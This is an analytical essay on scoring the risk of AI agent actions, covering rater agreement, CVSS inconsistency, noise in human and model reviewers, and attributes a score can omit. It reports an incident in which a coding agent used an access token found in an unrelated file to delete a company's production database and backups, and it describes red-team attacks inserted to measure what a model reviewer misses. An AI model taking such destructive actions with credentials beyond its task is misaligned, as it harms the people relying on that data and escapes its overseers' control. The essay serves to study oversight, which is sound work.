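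A company could apply Goldberg's method to its own reviewers, but a formula fitted to everyday approval logs would reproduce their habit of clicking "yes", since fitting removes only random lapses. It would be better to have several engineers separately rate all 64 combinations of the example score, with time to think and no agent waiting for an answer. In Goldberg's study, the psychologists' averaged judgements were more accurate than the typical psychologist or the typical formula. With only 64 combinations, the company could put the engineers' average ratings directly into a table without fitting a formula.

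## Whether the same action gets the same rating twice

The experts in those comparisons lost accuracy mainly because they were inconsistent, so a score ought to have a clear advantage here. How big it is depends on what "reproducible" means, because people use the word for three different claims:

- The formula gives the same result whenever it gets the same inputs.
- Two people who look at the same action enter the same inputs.
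- Someone who looks at the same action again months later enters the same inputs as before.

Anyone who works out 10 × (2 + 2 + 0) gets 40, but the emailed customer list scores 40 only if the rater considers it confidential rather than restricted. Two sensible people could disagree about that, and the same person could decide differently on different days.

A program that reads S from a file's label gets the same value every time. But someone chose that label or wrote the rule that assigns it, and someone else might have chosen differently. A score that takes an input from a model, as GuardianAgent's does for the likelihood of a privacy violation, has a similar weakness.

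### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases that two assessors rate the same. When most actions are harmless, this percentage overstates how consistent the assessors are. Suppose two assessors each rate the same 100 actions as high or low risk.

| | Second assessor: high | Second assessor: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: high | 10 | 10 | 20 |
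| First assessor: low | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. But two people who called 20% of actions high at random, without looking at them, would both say "high" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both say "low" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree on 68%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

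A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the assessors had agreed on 40 high and 40 low actions instead, observed agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6.

Percent agreement is even less useful when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose two assessors each flag 10 of 1,000 actions as dangerous, but both flag only 5 of the same actions. They agree on 99% of the actions, even though each missed half of those the other flagged. Kappa is about 0.49.

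When a scale has more than two levels, a weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports 30 pairs of ratings from two assessors who used a fixed rubric to score the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They chose the same level 18 times, differed by one level 11 times and differed by more than one level once. Kappa was 0.58 with penalties proportional to the distance between the ratings and 0.73 with penalties proportional to the square of that distance. Squaring makes a one-level difference count only a ninth as much as a three-level one. The assessors mostly disagreed when a project's documentation described a check but nothing in the software enforced it, apparently because the rubric did not specify how to score such cases.

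### One formula, 196 users

The best evidence on whether people enter the same inputs comes from CVSS, the severity score for software flaws. An assessor answers eight questions to compute its base score.

| Metric | Question | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | From where can an attacker exploit the flaw? | Network, adjacent network, local, physical |
| Attack Complexity | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low, high |
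| Privileges Required | What access must the attacker already have? | None, low, high |
| User Interaction | Does some other person have to take part? | None, required |
| Scope | Does the harm reach beyond the security boundary of the flawed component? | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality | How badly would an attack expose information? | None, low, high |
| Integrity | How badly would it let somebody alter information? | None, low, high |
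| Availability | How badly would it disrupt the component? | None, low, high |

A published formula turns each of the 2,592 combinations into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and 9.0 and above are Critical. Under the version 3.1 specification, the score is meant to be the same no matter who does the scoring.

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) tested this with 196 people who had been using CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each person rated four of eight security problems from short written descriptions. The researchers concentrated on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, three metrics that experts had told them cause arguments.

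Participants disagreed on all three. One flaw let a malicious PDF take over Adobe Acrobat. About 60% of participants called the attack vector local, because the program opens a file on the user's machine, and 40% called it network, because the file usually arrives over the internet. On User Interaction, the hard case was *stored cross-site scripting*, in which an attacker plants code on a web page and the code runs in the browser of everyone who visits. The official guidance counts the visit as an interaction, but only 58% of participants did. For a related flaw, in which the victim has to click a malicious link, 76% counted an interaction.

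Scope had the least consistent ratings. For each of the five flaws on which the researchers examined it, about 60% of participants chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed". Two participants picked at random would therefore agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% if both chose at random. The split was about the same whether the official answer was "changed", as it is for the two scripting flaws, or "unchanged", as it is for the other three, so the answers contained almost no information about the flaw being rated.

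The Acrobat flaw shows how such splits can affect a score. The table uses the version 3.1 formula and assumes that everyone agrees on the other six metrics and that people's answers on Attack Vector and Scope are independent.

| Attack Vector | Scope | Score | Band | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Unchanged | 7.8 | High | 36% |
| Local | Changed | 8.6 | High | 24% |
| Network | Unchanged | 8.8 | High | 24% |
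| Network | Changed | 9.6 | Critical | 16% |

The official score is 7.8. Only about a third of users would reach that score, but five in six would choose the right band. A company that patches critical flaws first would treat this flaw differently depending on who rated it.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same problems again, mixed with two that were new to them. Of these participants, 68% put at least one of the repeated problems in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed, or 43%. The two percentages are consistent, because if each rating has a 43% chance of changing, the chance that at least one of two changes is 1 − 0.57², or about 68%. Of the 51 changes, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the participants had not become stricter or more lenient, and their ratings seem to have varied more or less at random.

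These figures probably overstate the inconsistency of everyday CVSS ratings. The researchers picked metrics that they expected to cause trouble. Half of the repeat ratings concerned two minor weaknesses, including a web server that reveals its version number, and some participants didn't consider these weaknesses vulnerabilities. At work, assessors also know more about the product than a one-paragraph description contains, and 55% of the participants said that colleagues always or often review their scores. However, most participants found the descriptions clear and said that they often rate similar problems.

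Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how many contested metrics participants got right. Participants did better if they consulted the official documents while rating, or if they knew how the documents settle certain awkward cases. About 30% had never read the documents. These findings suggest that an organisation scoring agent actions will improve consistency more by showing raters written definitions while they rate than by hiring experienced raters. One participant admitted to arbitrarily choosing "physical" as the attack vector to get a low score, which suggests hiding the total until the rater has entered every attribute.

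### What version 4.0 changed

In 2023 FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, released version 4.0, which changed several metrics on which people had disagreed. Qualys' *Understanding CVSS v4 and everything you need to know* (2023) explains that "required" user interaction is now either passive or active, which presumably helps with cases like a web page that the victim only has to visit. Version 4.0 also drops Scope because its lack of clarity led different providers to score inconsistently, according to a copy of the Qualys post on Vulners, a vulnerability database. Assessors instead rate confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any systems affected through it. INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, says that the new version also splits the old Attack Complexity metric into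 attack complexity and attack requirements. The base score now has eleven metrics instead of eight.

Splitting a vague question into narrower ones should help raters agree, but it also gives them more questions to disagree on. In the forum post *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, someone who rates flaws in XWiki, an open-source wiki program, reports difficulty with the replacement for Scope. The problem is again cross-site scripting, because it is hard to decide whether it harms the browser as a separate system. This is a single anecdote, but most participants in the survey by Wunder and colleagues got this kind of flaw wrong.

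Agreement looks much better in a later study by Aviv and colleagues, who scored threats to Google's payment protocol with a formula that builds on version 4.0 metrics. Eight experts rated threats independently, and pairs of them agreed on the severity band 92.3% of the time. Some of this agreement is due to chance. If every rater put one threat in six in the High band (the share in the published catalogue) and the rest in one lower band, random ratings would agree 72% of the time, and 92.3% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.72. The formula also raises agreement, because it averages the CVSS score with another number, which halves any difference in the CVSS part. The experts rated different problems from those in the survey, so their agreement can't show that version 4.0 is more consistent than 3.1.

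*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares how the organisations that publish vulnerability records rate flaws with identical descriptions. The ratings use version 3.1, but according to the paper the method should also work for 4.0. Oracle, which has published many such records, rated them consistently. An organisation with settled conventions can evidently be far more consistent than a group of strangers, though its ratings may still differ from everyone else's.

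Whether different formulas agree, such as the two scorers that Dutta and Moharir wrote for agents, is a separate question. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found kappas of about zero between CVSS and several other systems, including one that predicts whether attackers will exploit a flaw. These systems measure different things, so the low agreement is little evidence of careless rating. But a company that changes its scoring method shouldn't expect its priorities to stay the same.

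### Noise without a formula

Judgement without a formula can vary more than the people who rely on it expect. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a test at an insurance company in which underwriters independently set premiums for the same five fictitious customers. The typical gap between two underwriters was 55% of their average, as when one sets a premium of $7,250 and the other $12,750. Most of the underwriters and their managers had expected a gap about a fifth as large. In another of the book's examples, two psychiatrists independently diagnosed 426 hospital patients and named the same illness only half the time.

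The book calls unwanted variation of this kind *noise* and divides it into three parts:

- *Level noise* is variation in how strict people are overall. One engineer approves almost everything and another is suspicious of most requests.
- *Stable pattern noise* comes from lasting differences in what people worry about. Two engineers may approve equally many requests, but one cares more about leaks and the other about administrator rights.
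- *Occasion noise* is variation within one person, for example between a fresh reviewer at nine in the morning and the same reviewer after fifty prompts.

An invented example shows how to separate the first two. Three engineers rate the danger of two actions from 0 to 90 without a formula.

| Engineer | Emailing a confidential list outside | Granting administrator rights | Engineer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
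| Anna | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Ben | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Chen | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Average for the action | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The average squared difference between a rating and the average for its action is 467. Of this, 200 is level noise, because Chen's average is 20 points above the overall average and Anna's and Ben's are each 10 points below it. The other 267 is pattern noise, because Anna and Ben are equally strict but rank the two actions in opposite orders. If Chen rated less strictly, the level noise could be removed, but Anna and Ben would still disagree. To find out how much of the 267 is occasion noise, the company would have to ask all three to rate the actions again after they had forgotten their first answers.

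Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein think stable patterns usually account for more noise than differences in strictness do, and that occasion noise is often a small share of the total, though they call these proportions tentative. They recommend a *noise audit*, in which colleagues independently judge the same carefully prepared cases. This is especially practical for agent actions because nobody has to know the right answers. A company could measure noise in a week even if it would need years to record enough harms to test validity.

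The underwriters' 55% and the 43% of CVSS ratings that changed can't be compared to show which method is more consistent, because the first is a gap in dollars and the second is a share of changed categories. A fair test would have two groups of engineers rate the same actions, one with the score and one without.

But a score makes disagreement easier to diagnose. Two underwriters' premiums can differ by $5,500 without showing why. If two people score an email at 40 and 50, they can compare their values for S, A and P and find that one of them considered the list restricted. They can then settle that question for all such lists. Wunder and colleagues could identify Scope as a problem only because CVSS makes people enter it separately.

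### Asking a model reviewer twice

A model reviewer often has some occasion noise, even though it doesn't tire or have bad days. A language model normally chooses among likely next words partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely word, its output can vary.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature 0. The model compared two AI-written answers to each of 50 prompts, repeating every comparison ten times with identical inputs. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of the prompts. On the other ten, any two runs disagreed 32% of the time on average. The same assistant won overall in every run, so the inconsistency hardly matters for comparing the two assistants, but it matters more at an approval gate, where each verdict decides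 what happens to one action.

Older models did worse. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, contradicted their earlier verdicts about 14% of the time on average. They were perfectly consistent on many questions and close to random on a few, and the highest rate on any question was 56%. Both ran at temperature 1, which makes output more random than lower settings do. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model gave the same judgement across three runs in only 61.3% of cases on one set of conversations.

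A model can also give consistent verdicts over repeated runs without basing them on the right things. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares repeated runs, then swaps the order of the two answers being compared and checks whether the verdict changes. The table shows four of its judges on JudgeBench, a set of comparison tasks. Alpha is similar to kappa but works for any number of runs.

| Model | Agreement between runs (alpha) | Verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places |
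|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% |

Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was the most repeatable of the four, but on more than a third of the tasks its verdict depended on which answer came first. A company that only reran its reviewer on identical inputs would have judged this model the best. The company should also vary details that ought not to matter, such as the order of files in a request. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) varied the wording, for example by adding social-media fillers. These changes altered about 12% of a Llama model's verdicts but only about 2% of a GPT model's, and newer or larger models were generally more stable.

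Switching to a different model can affect ratings more than rerunning the same one. *RAudit* (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 judge identical responses from five models, and the choice of judge affected the findings for three of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was classed as "discerning" with GPT-4o as the judge but "sycophantic" with GPT-5.2. A company could see a similar change if its supplier updates the model behind its reviewer, even if the company's policy stays the same.

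The closest study to risk rating is *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues at Visa (2026). Five models explained what makes merchants more or less risky, then scored their own and each other's explanations out of 10, with ten passes each. The spread across the ten passes could be small. GPT-5.1, for example, gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet's explanations 9.02 with a standard deviation of 0.12. However, the instructions appear to ask each model to make the ten passes and calculate the spread itself, so the passes may not have been independent. Lasting differences were larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its own explanations 0.77 points higher than the other models did, while GPT-5.1 rated its own 0.33 points lower. On average, the models also gave scores 0.46 points higher than 26 payment experts did. In the terms of *Noise*, the models had little occasion noise but clear differences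 in level and pattern.

Most of this evidence concerns models that judge text rather than approve or block actions, but the arithmetic of repeated verdicts should be the same. If a reviewer blocks a borderline action in 80% of runs and allows it in the other 20%, two runs disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, the rate that Gemini 2.5 Pro showed on its difficult prompts. Taking the majority of three runs lowers the chance that the action is allowed from 20% to 10.4%, and two such majorities disagree 19% of the time. This takes three times as much computing, and it doesn't help if the model is wrong in most runs.

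A panel of different models can also cancel out some of the lasting differences between them. *AURA-EVAL* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) has three model judges vote on whether an agent's next action is safe, and leaves cases without a majority out of its main results. An approval gate has to handle every case, but it can send those without a majority to a person. A split vote is probably a better reason than most to interrupt someone, because it identifies an action on which the verdict was unstable.

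### One level at a threshold

A disagreement about a score's inputs matters if it changes what happens to the action. Suppose an agent wants to read a customer's medical note. If the person who labels the data classes the note as restricted, the example score is 10 × (3 + 0 + 0) = 30 and the read needs approval. If they class it as confidential, the score is 20 and the read runs at once. A weighted kappa would treat this disagreement as minor because the two classes are adjacent, but the disagreement determines whether anybody checks the action.

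The same one-level disagreement has no effect if the agent tries to email the note outside, because the score is 50 or 40 and the action needs approval either way. For every combination of A and P, two people can differ by one level on S in three places, which makes 48 possible disagreements. Fifteen of them, or 31%, change the treatment. If the people who class data differed by one level as often as the two assessors of security controls did, in 11 of 30 cases, and all combinations were equally common, about 11% of actions would get different treatment depending on who labelled the data. The rate would be higher for an agent that mostly reads sensitive records, because plain reads of confidential and restricted data fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

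Better definitions reduce such disagreements, but some cases will stay doubtful. One remedy is a tie-breaking rule. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* gives ambiguous cases the lower score for control strength, which is the cautious choice. The equivalent for data would be to use the higher class whenever the labeller is unsure. People would then disagree less, but more harmless actions would wait for approval. Another remedy is to make the consequences less abrupt, for example by letting actions that score 20 run with extra logging, so that a wrong label delays the check instead of preventing it.

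### The same mistake every time

Suppose somebody labels a payroll file "internal" when it should be "restricted". Every time an agent reads the file, the read scores 10 and runs at once, when it should score 30 and wait for approval. If the agent reads the file 500 times, all 500 reads get the same wrong score.

*Noise* uses a standard formula to combine this kind of consistent error, called *bias*, with noise:

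mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is the average error and noise is the spread around that average. If a score is always 20 points too low, its mean squared error is 20² + 0² = 400. A reviewer who is right on average, but whose ratings have a standard deviation of 20, also has 0² + 20² = 400. By this measure they are equally inaccurate, but different remedies work for each. Averaging four independent reviewers halves the standard deviation and cuts the error to 100, whereas computing the score four times leaves it at 400. Adding 20 points to the score would remove its error completely, provided that somebody discovers that the score is 20 points too low.

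Reproducibility can't reveal a wrong label, but it makes one much easier to correct. If the log contains S, A and P for every action, an auditor who notices the payroll file can see that the wrong label caused the low score. She can correct the label, which fixes all future reads, and search the log for the 500 earlier reads. She can also apply proposed new weights to last month's actions and see which they would have treated differently. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 user guide* (2023) requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to include the individual metric values, so that others can see how the score was derived.

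An approval by an engineer or a model reviewer is harder to correct in this way. The engineer may not remember why she allowed a particular read, and an auditor who finds one mistaken approval can't tell from it which others rest on the same mistake. With a score, the auditor can tell, as long as the log records which label and which version of the formula the program used. Without those records, an old action may score 10 in the log and 30 when the auditor recomputes it, and she won't know whether the program made a mistake or somebody has since changed the label.

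## What happens when an attribute is missing

An auditor can find the payroll file's wrong label because the log has a field for labels, but she can't use the log to find a dangerous property that has no field. Suppose an agent that maintains supplier records changes a supplier's phone number and, a week later, the same supplier's bank account number. Both are reversible writes to internal data with no privilege change, so both score 10 × (1 + 1 + 0) = 20 and run immediately. Yet an error in the phone number only stops people from reaching the supplier by phone, while an error in the bank account number sends the next payment to a stranger.

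An *omitted attribute* is a property that affects the harm an action can do but is not part of the score. In this case, the omitted attribute is whether a record determines where money goes. When people complain that "the score missed it", they may mean this or one of three other faults, each of which needs a different fix.

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted attribute | Nothing in S, A or P reflects whether a record controls payments | A new attribute or a hard rule |
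| Wrong weight | Reading a restricted record scores 30, deleting a trivial internal file 40 | Different numbers |
| Wrong record | A payroll file carries the label "internal" | A corrected label |
| Broad category | "Reversible write" covers changes that take a minute to undo and changes that take two days | A split level |

The company can tell a missing attribute from a wrong weight by comparing the recorded values. Changing a phone number and changing a bank account number have the same S, A and P, so any formula gives them the same score, whether it adds, multiplies or takes the maximum. Moving the threshold would not separate them either, because both changes would still fall on the same side of it.

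It isn't always clear whether an attribute is missing or a category is too broad. Bank details could be classed as confidential instead of internal, which would raise the change's score to 30 and send it for approval. But the danger is in altering them. Exposing them does little harm, because suppliers print them on every invoice. The federal standard FIPS 199 rates confidentiality and integrity separately for this reason, while the example score uses one number for both. The change is also only partly reversible, because an engineer can restore the old account number in seconds but can't recall a payment sent in the meantime.

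Even careful measurement can fail to reveal a missing attribute. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes to supplier records, all with the same risk score, and 20 of them are to bank accounts. One ordinary change in 20 is wrong, at a cost of $10, and one bank change in 50 is wrong, at a cost of $50,000. The expected loss is $0.50 for an ordinary change and $1,000 for a bank change, and the average over all 10,000 is about $2.50. If each approval costs $3 in staff time, the company would correctly conclude that checking every change with this score isn't worthwhile. Yet the 20 bank changes account for 80% of the expected loss, and checking only those would cost $60.

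### Why every rule covers too much and too little

Careful design reduces such cases but can't eliminate them, as the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule has a justification, which is the goal behind it, and a factual condition that somebody can check. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule is meant to prevent annoyance, but its condition is being a dog, which only makes annoyance more likely. The rule is *over-inclusive* because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and *under-inclusive* because it doesn't keep out bears and pigs. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), an article summarising Schauer's account, adds the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen, which excludes some younger people who would drive responsibly and allows some older ones who don't.

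The example score has the same structure. Its justification is to stop harmful actions, and its conditions are data class, action type and privilege change. It is under-inclusive for the bank account. It is over-inclusive when an agent deletes an unwanted internal scratch file, because the deletion scores 40 and waits for approval. Schauer notes that larger categories are more likely to misfit in both directions, and the score's categories are large because only 64 rows cover everything an agent can do. He also points out that a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly can still fail in circumstances nobody could have imagined when writing it, so we can never know that a list of attributes is complete.

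Schauer doesn't think this makes rules defective. As DeCew explains in a review of the book, a misfit raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it. For Schauer, a rule is something people follow even where it misfits. An official who sets it aside whenever it gives the wrong result is treating it as a rule of thumb and deciding each case on its merits. A program that enforces a score is an extreme case of rule-following, since it will let the thousandth bank account change run exactly like the first. Schauer also describes a middle position, in which a decision-maker judges each case as a whole but gives some weight to the value of having a rule. An engineer with authority to depart from a score could work this way.

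### The usual omissions

Most attributes missing from action scores fall into a few groups. Each row of the table pairs a harmless action with a harmful one. Both score 20 and run immediately, assuming the company's software counts any code upload as a reversible write.

| Missing fact | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Upload internal code to the team's private repository | Upload it to a public one |
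| Purpose | Read a customer's confidential file to answer her question | Read it to profile her for an advertiser |
| Quantity | Read one confidential record | Read 50,000 |
| Earlier actions | Overwrite a file that has a backup | Overwrite it after switching the backups off |
| Dependence | Change a setting on a server nobody uses | Change it on the server that takes orders |
| Combination | Add a supplier, or approve an invoice | Add a supplier, then approve its invoice |

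Some missing attributes are easy to fill in. The destination and the number of records are often in the request, where software can read them before the action runs. Recording dependence requires an inventory of which systems rely on which, and many companies don't have an accurate one. Taking earlier actions into account requires a record of the session and a way to tell which steps matter. Purpose is the hardest to record because somebody has to interpret what the user asked for.

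The difficulty with combinations is different, because no single step is the harmful one. Accountants have long handled the supplier example by forbidding the same person to do both steps. A score can include such pairs, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. With 64 kinds of action, there are 4,096 ordered pairs and 262,144 sequences of three.

Supplying missing facts also helps reviewers that don't use a score. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work to see what auto mode would miss. Anthropic then gave the model reviewer more context, mainly whether a repository is public, the state of its files, and rules on which data may go where. The company explains that the same upload "can be routine or an exfiltration depending on where it lands". A command that discards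 uncommitted work is harmless if there is no uncommitted work, so the reviewer now gets the repository's status before it judges such a command.

Apollo retested the reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The new misses are a small sign that extra information can also make a verdict worse. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because the changes were made at the same time, the result can't show how much any one fact contributed. The attacks were also designed to find weaknesses rather than to resemble ordinary work.

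### The database that an agent deleted

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both live data and the volume's backups. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived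 to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the token, the request and the lack of any way to undo it. Crane writes that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds and concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data, which both parties confirmed, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

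The type of action is the recorded attribute most likely to have caught this. If the bookings count as confidential, deleting them irreversibly scores 10 × (2 + 3 + 0) = 50, and even an internal test volume scores 40. The example score would therefore have sent the request for approval if the software had recognised it as an irreversible delete, but it might not have, for two reasons. First, the agent sent the deletion inside a web request from the command line instead of using a tool named "delete volume", so a program that rates actions by tool name would have recorded something like "network request". Second, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. A designer who had only tried the dashboard would have entered A = 1, and a volume thought to hold internal data would have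 scored 20.

Approval might not have been enough either. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which didn't show whether it was a test volume or a live one. An approver who knew that the agent was working in staging would probably have assumed it was a test volume. The request lacked the environment, an attribute that has only two or three possible values and that a hosting provider can look up. Including it in the prompt would have let the approver make an informed decision.

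There was also an earlier chance to stop the agent. Its request has P = 0 because the request changed nobody's privileges, but the agent was using a privilege that no one had given it for this task. An attribute for whether a credential was issued for the current task would have flagged the token before deletion became an issue, and would also have flagged it if the agent had tried to read customer data instead. Of the three attributes, I expect the type of action to catch the widest range of similar accidents, since it requires the least knowledge of a company's systems.

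Crane asked the agent to explain itself and published its answer, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The model produced this explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. But it does suggest a problem with letting an agent fill in the attributes of its own actions, because an agent that has misunderstood which system it is working on will record its mistake as a fact.

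Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface can now also be reversed within 48 hours. This makes the action safer and lowers A from 3 to 1 in the example score, so deleting an internal volume now scores 20 and runs without approval. That is mostly reasonable, but the rental firms would still have been without a Saturday morning's bookings until somebody restored the volume. If nobody opens a volume for three days, the loss becomes permanent before anyone notices. The score is also missing an attribute for how soon someone would notice a mistake.

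A case from September 2026 shows the same weakness in approvals. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told an agent to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. One test folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the live files. When the agent cleared the folder, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files. The story rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. If it is accurate, an approver would have seen a request to clear a test folder and could not have recognised the risk without knowing where the links led.

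### The same flaw in a hospital and a café

The CVSS base score covers qualities of a software flaw that stay constant wherever the software runs, so a flaw gets the same base score in a hospital's infusion pump as in a café's menu display. *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021) criticised the score for this. Wunder and colleagues summarise the objection as a failure to account for context or for consequences to human life, for example when the flaw is in a medical device. Security Intelligence, a security news site, quotes the critics as having "no evidence" that CVSS reflects the type of data a system processes or the material consequences of an attack. Their report adds that CVSS ignores how flaws combine, although an attacker may use one to reach another. *The CVSS Deception* (Islam, 2024) also lists missing dependencies and overlooked privacy among companies'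 problems with the score.

FIRST reasonably answers part of this criticism by saying that CVSS measures severity, not risk, and should not be a company's only basis for ranking threats. Its specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, also provides environmental metrics that let users adjust the score for their own security controls and the importance of the affected system. But these metrics are optional, and if nobody fills them in, the effect is the same as if CVSS had omitted them.

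Leaving it blank is understandable, because the organisation that publishes a base score doesn't know where its readers run the software, and the readers, who do know, would have to adjust the score for every flaw themselves. A CVSS assessment takes about five minutes on average in the survey by Wunder and colleagues. If an adjustment takes as long, adjusting the scores for 1,000 flaws would take about 83 hours. Similarly, the makers of an agent tool can label it "edits supplier records", but they can't know which of a customer's fields determine where payments go.

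Missing context also produces false alarms. *CVSS is dead to us*, a blog post by the maintainer of the data-transfer program curl, criticizes security scanners that raise an alert for any flaw above a certain score. The post describes users who delete parts of their operating system to silence such alerts. Some also have contracts that require them to deal with an alert within a set number of days, whatever the flaw could do on their machines. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) proposes decision trees that consider more of the context.

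### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of an omitted attribute. A formula is good at predicting whether a man will go to the cinema on a given evening, but then he breaks his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that few or none occurred in the data used to build it.

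Meehl meant this partly as a warning, because experts who may overrule a formula find exceptions like the broken leg too often. A broken leg is easy to verify, and it almost certainly rules out an evening at the cinema. The special circumstances that experts cite, such as an impression that an applicant "really wants the job", usually have neither property. An engineer who releases an action because the agent "has been reliable all week" makes the same kind of exception.

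With agents, the two directions of error have very different costs. Let *q* be the probability that a reviewer is right to make an exception, *D* the cost of a needless delay and *H* the harm from a bad action. Stopping an action that the score would let run is worthwhile when

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *D*, or *q* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If a delay costs $3 and a misdirected payment costs $50,000, the reviewer needs to be right only about once in 17,000 times to justify stopping an action that the score would release. Her probability of being right, *q*, must exceed *H* / (*D* + *H*), or 99.994%, to justify releasing an action that the score would hold back. Meehl's warning therefore matters most for exceptions that let an action go ahead. But the calculation covers one action at a time, and a reviewer who stopped everything on odds like these would halt the agent's work.

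A change of bank account is also common, unlike the broken leg. A company that changes supplier accounts every month can write the exception into the score, so it doesn't need an expert to spot it each time.

### What the remedies cost

Adding attributes is the direct remedy, but each one needs definitions, data and someone to settle doubtful cases. One more attribute with four levels turns 64 combinations into 256. It also raises the maximum of the example score from 90 to 120. A designer who raised the approval threshold in proportion, from 30 to 40, would let an agent read restricted records without approval. Leaving the threshold at 30 avoids this, but as more attributes are added, more harmless actions reach 30 by being slightly unusual in three respects.

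For a single known gap, a hard rule such as "changes to payment details always need approval" takes less work and doesn't affect other scores. Engineers can also split a tool in two, one for contact details and one for payment details, so that the tool's name shows which kind of details the action changes.

Treating unknown values as high works when the score has a field for the attribute but the field is empty. If an unlabelled file counts as restricted, reading it scores 30 and needs approval. If an agent reads 300 files a day and one in five has no label, that makes 60 approvals, or three hours of work at three minutes each. The people doing it will soon want to label everything "internal". The method also doesn't change the score for the supplier's bank account, because all three of its values are known.

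An "anything else?" question asks whoever proposes or approves an action to mention relevant facts that the fields don't cover. It is the only remedy here that can reveal such a fact, Meehl's "broken leg", before the action does harm. If the question appeared on every prompt, users would presumably click through it out of habit, as they do with the prompts themselves, so it fits better at the start of a task, when the user reviews a plan. Given Meehl's warning, an answer should be able to make an action require approval, but not exempt it from approval. Facts that come up repeatedly are good candidates for new attributes.

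Incident reviews can also suggest attributes to add. After each harm, an engineer can look for harmless actions with the same recorded values as the action that caused it. If there are many, the score is missing an attribute, and changing the weights won't help. For PocketOS, the matching harmless action would be deleting an unused test volume. This method works only after somebody has suffered the harm, noticed it and traced it back to the action.

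### Looking where the score is low

A company that examines only high-scoring actions can find harmless actions that scored too high (over-inclusion) but not dangerous actions that scored too low (under-inclusion). Anthropic's comparison of harm under manual approval and auto mode has a similar limit, because it doesn't estimate harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems didn't flag.

Reviewing a random sample of low-scoring actions can reveal dangerous ones that the score misses. Suppose a company reviews all 200 of its high-scoring actions and finds 20 dangerous ones, then reviews a random 300 of its 10,000 low-scoring actions and finds one. One in 300 suggests about 33 in 10,000, so there may be more dangerous actions below the threshold than above it. An estimate based on a single finding is very uncertain, and anything from 1 to about 180 would be plausible. Even so, the company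 now has a reason to look further, which it could not have got from reviewing only the high-scoring actions.

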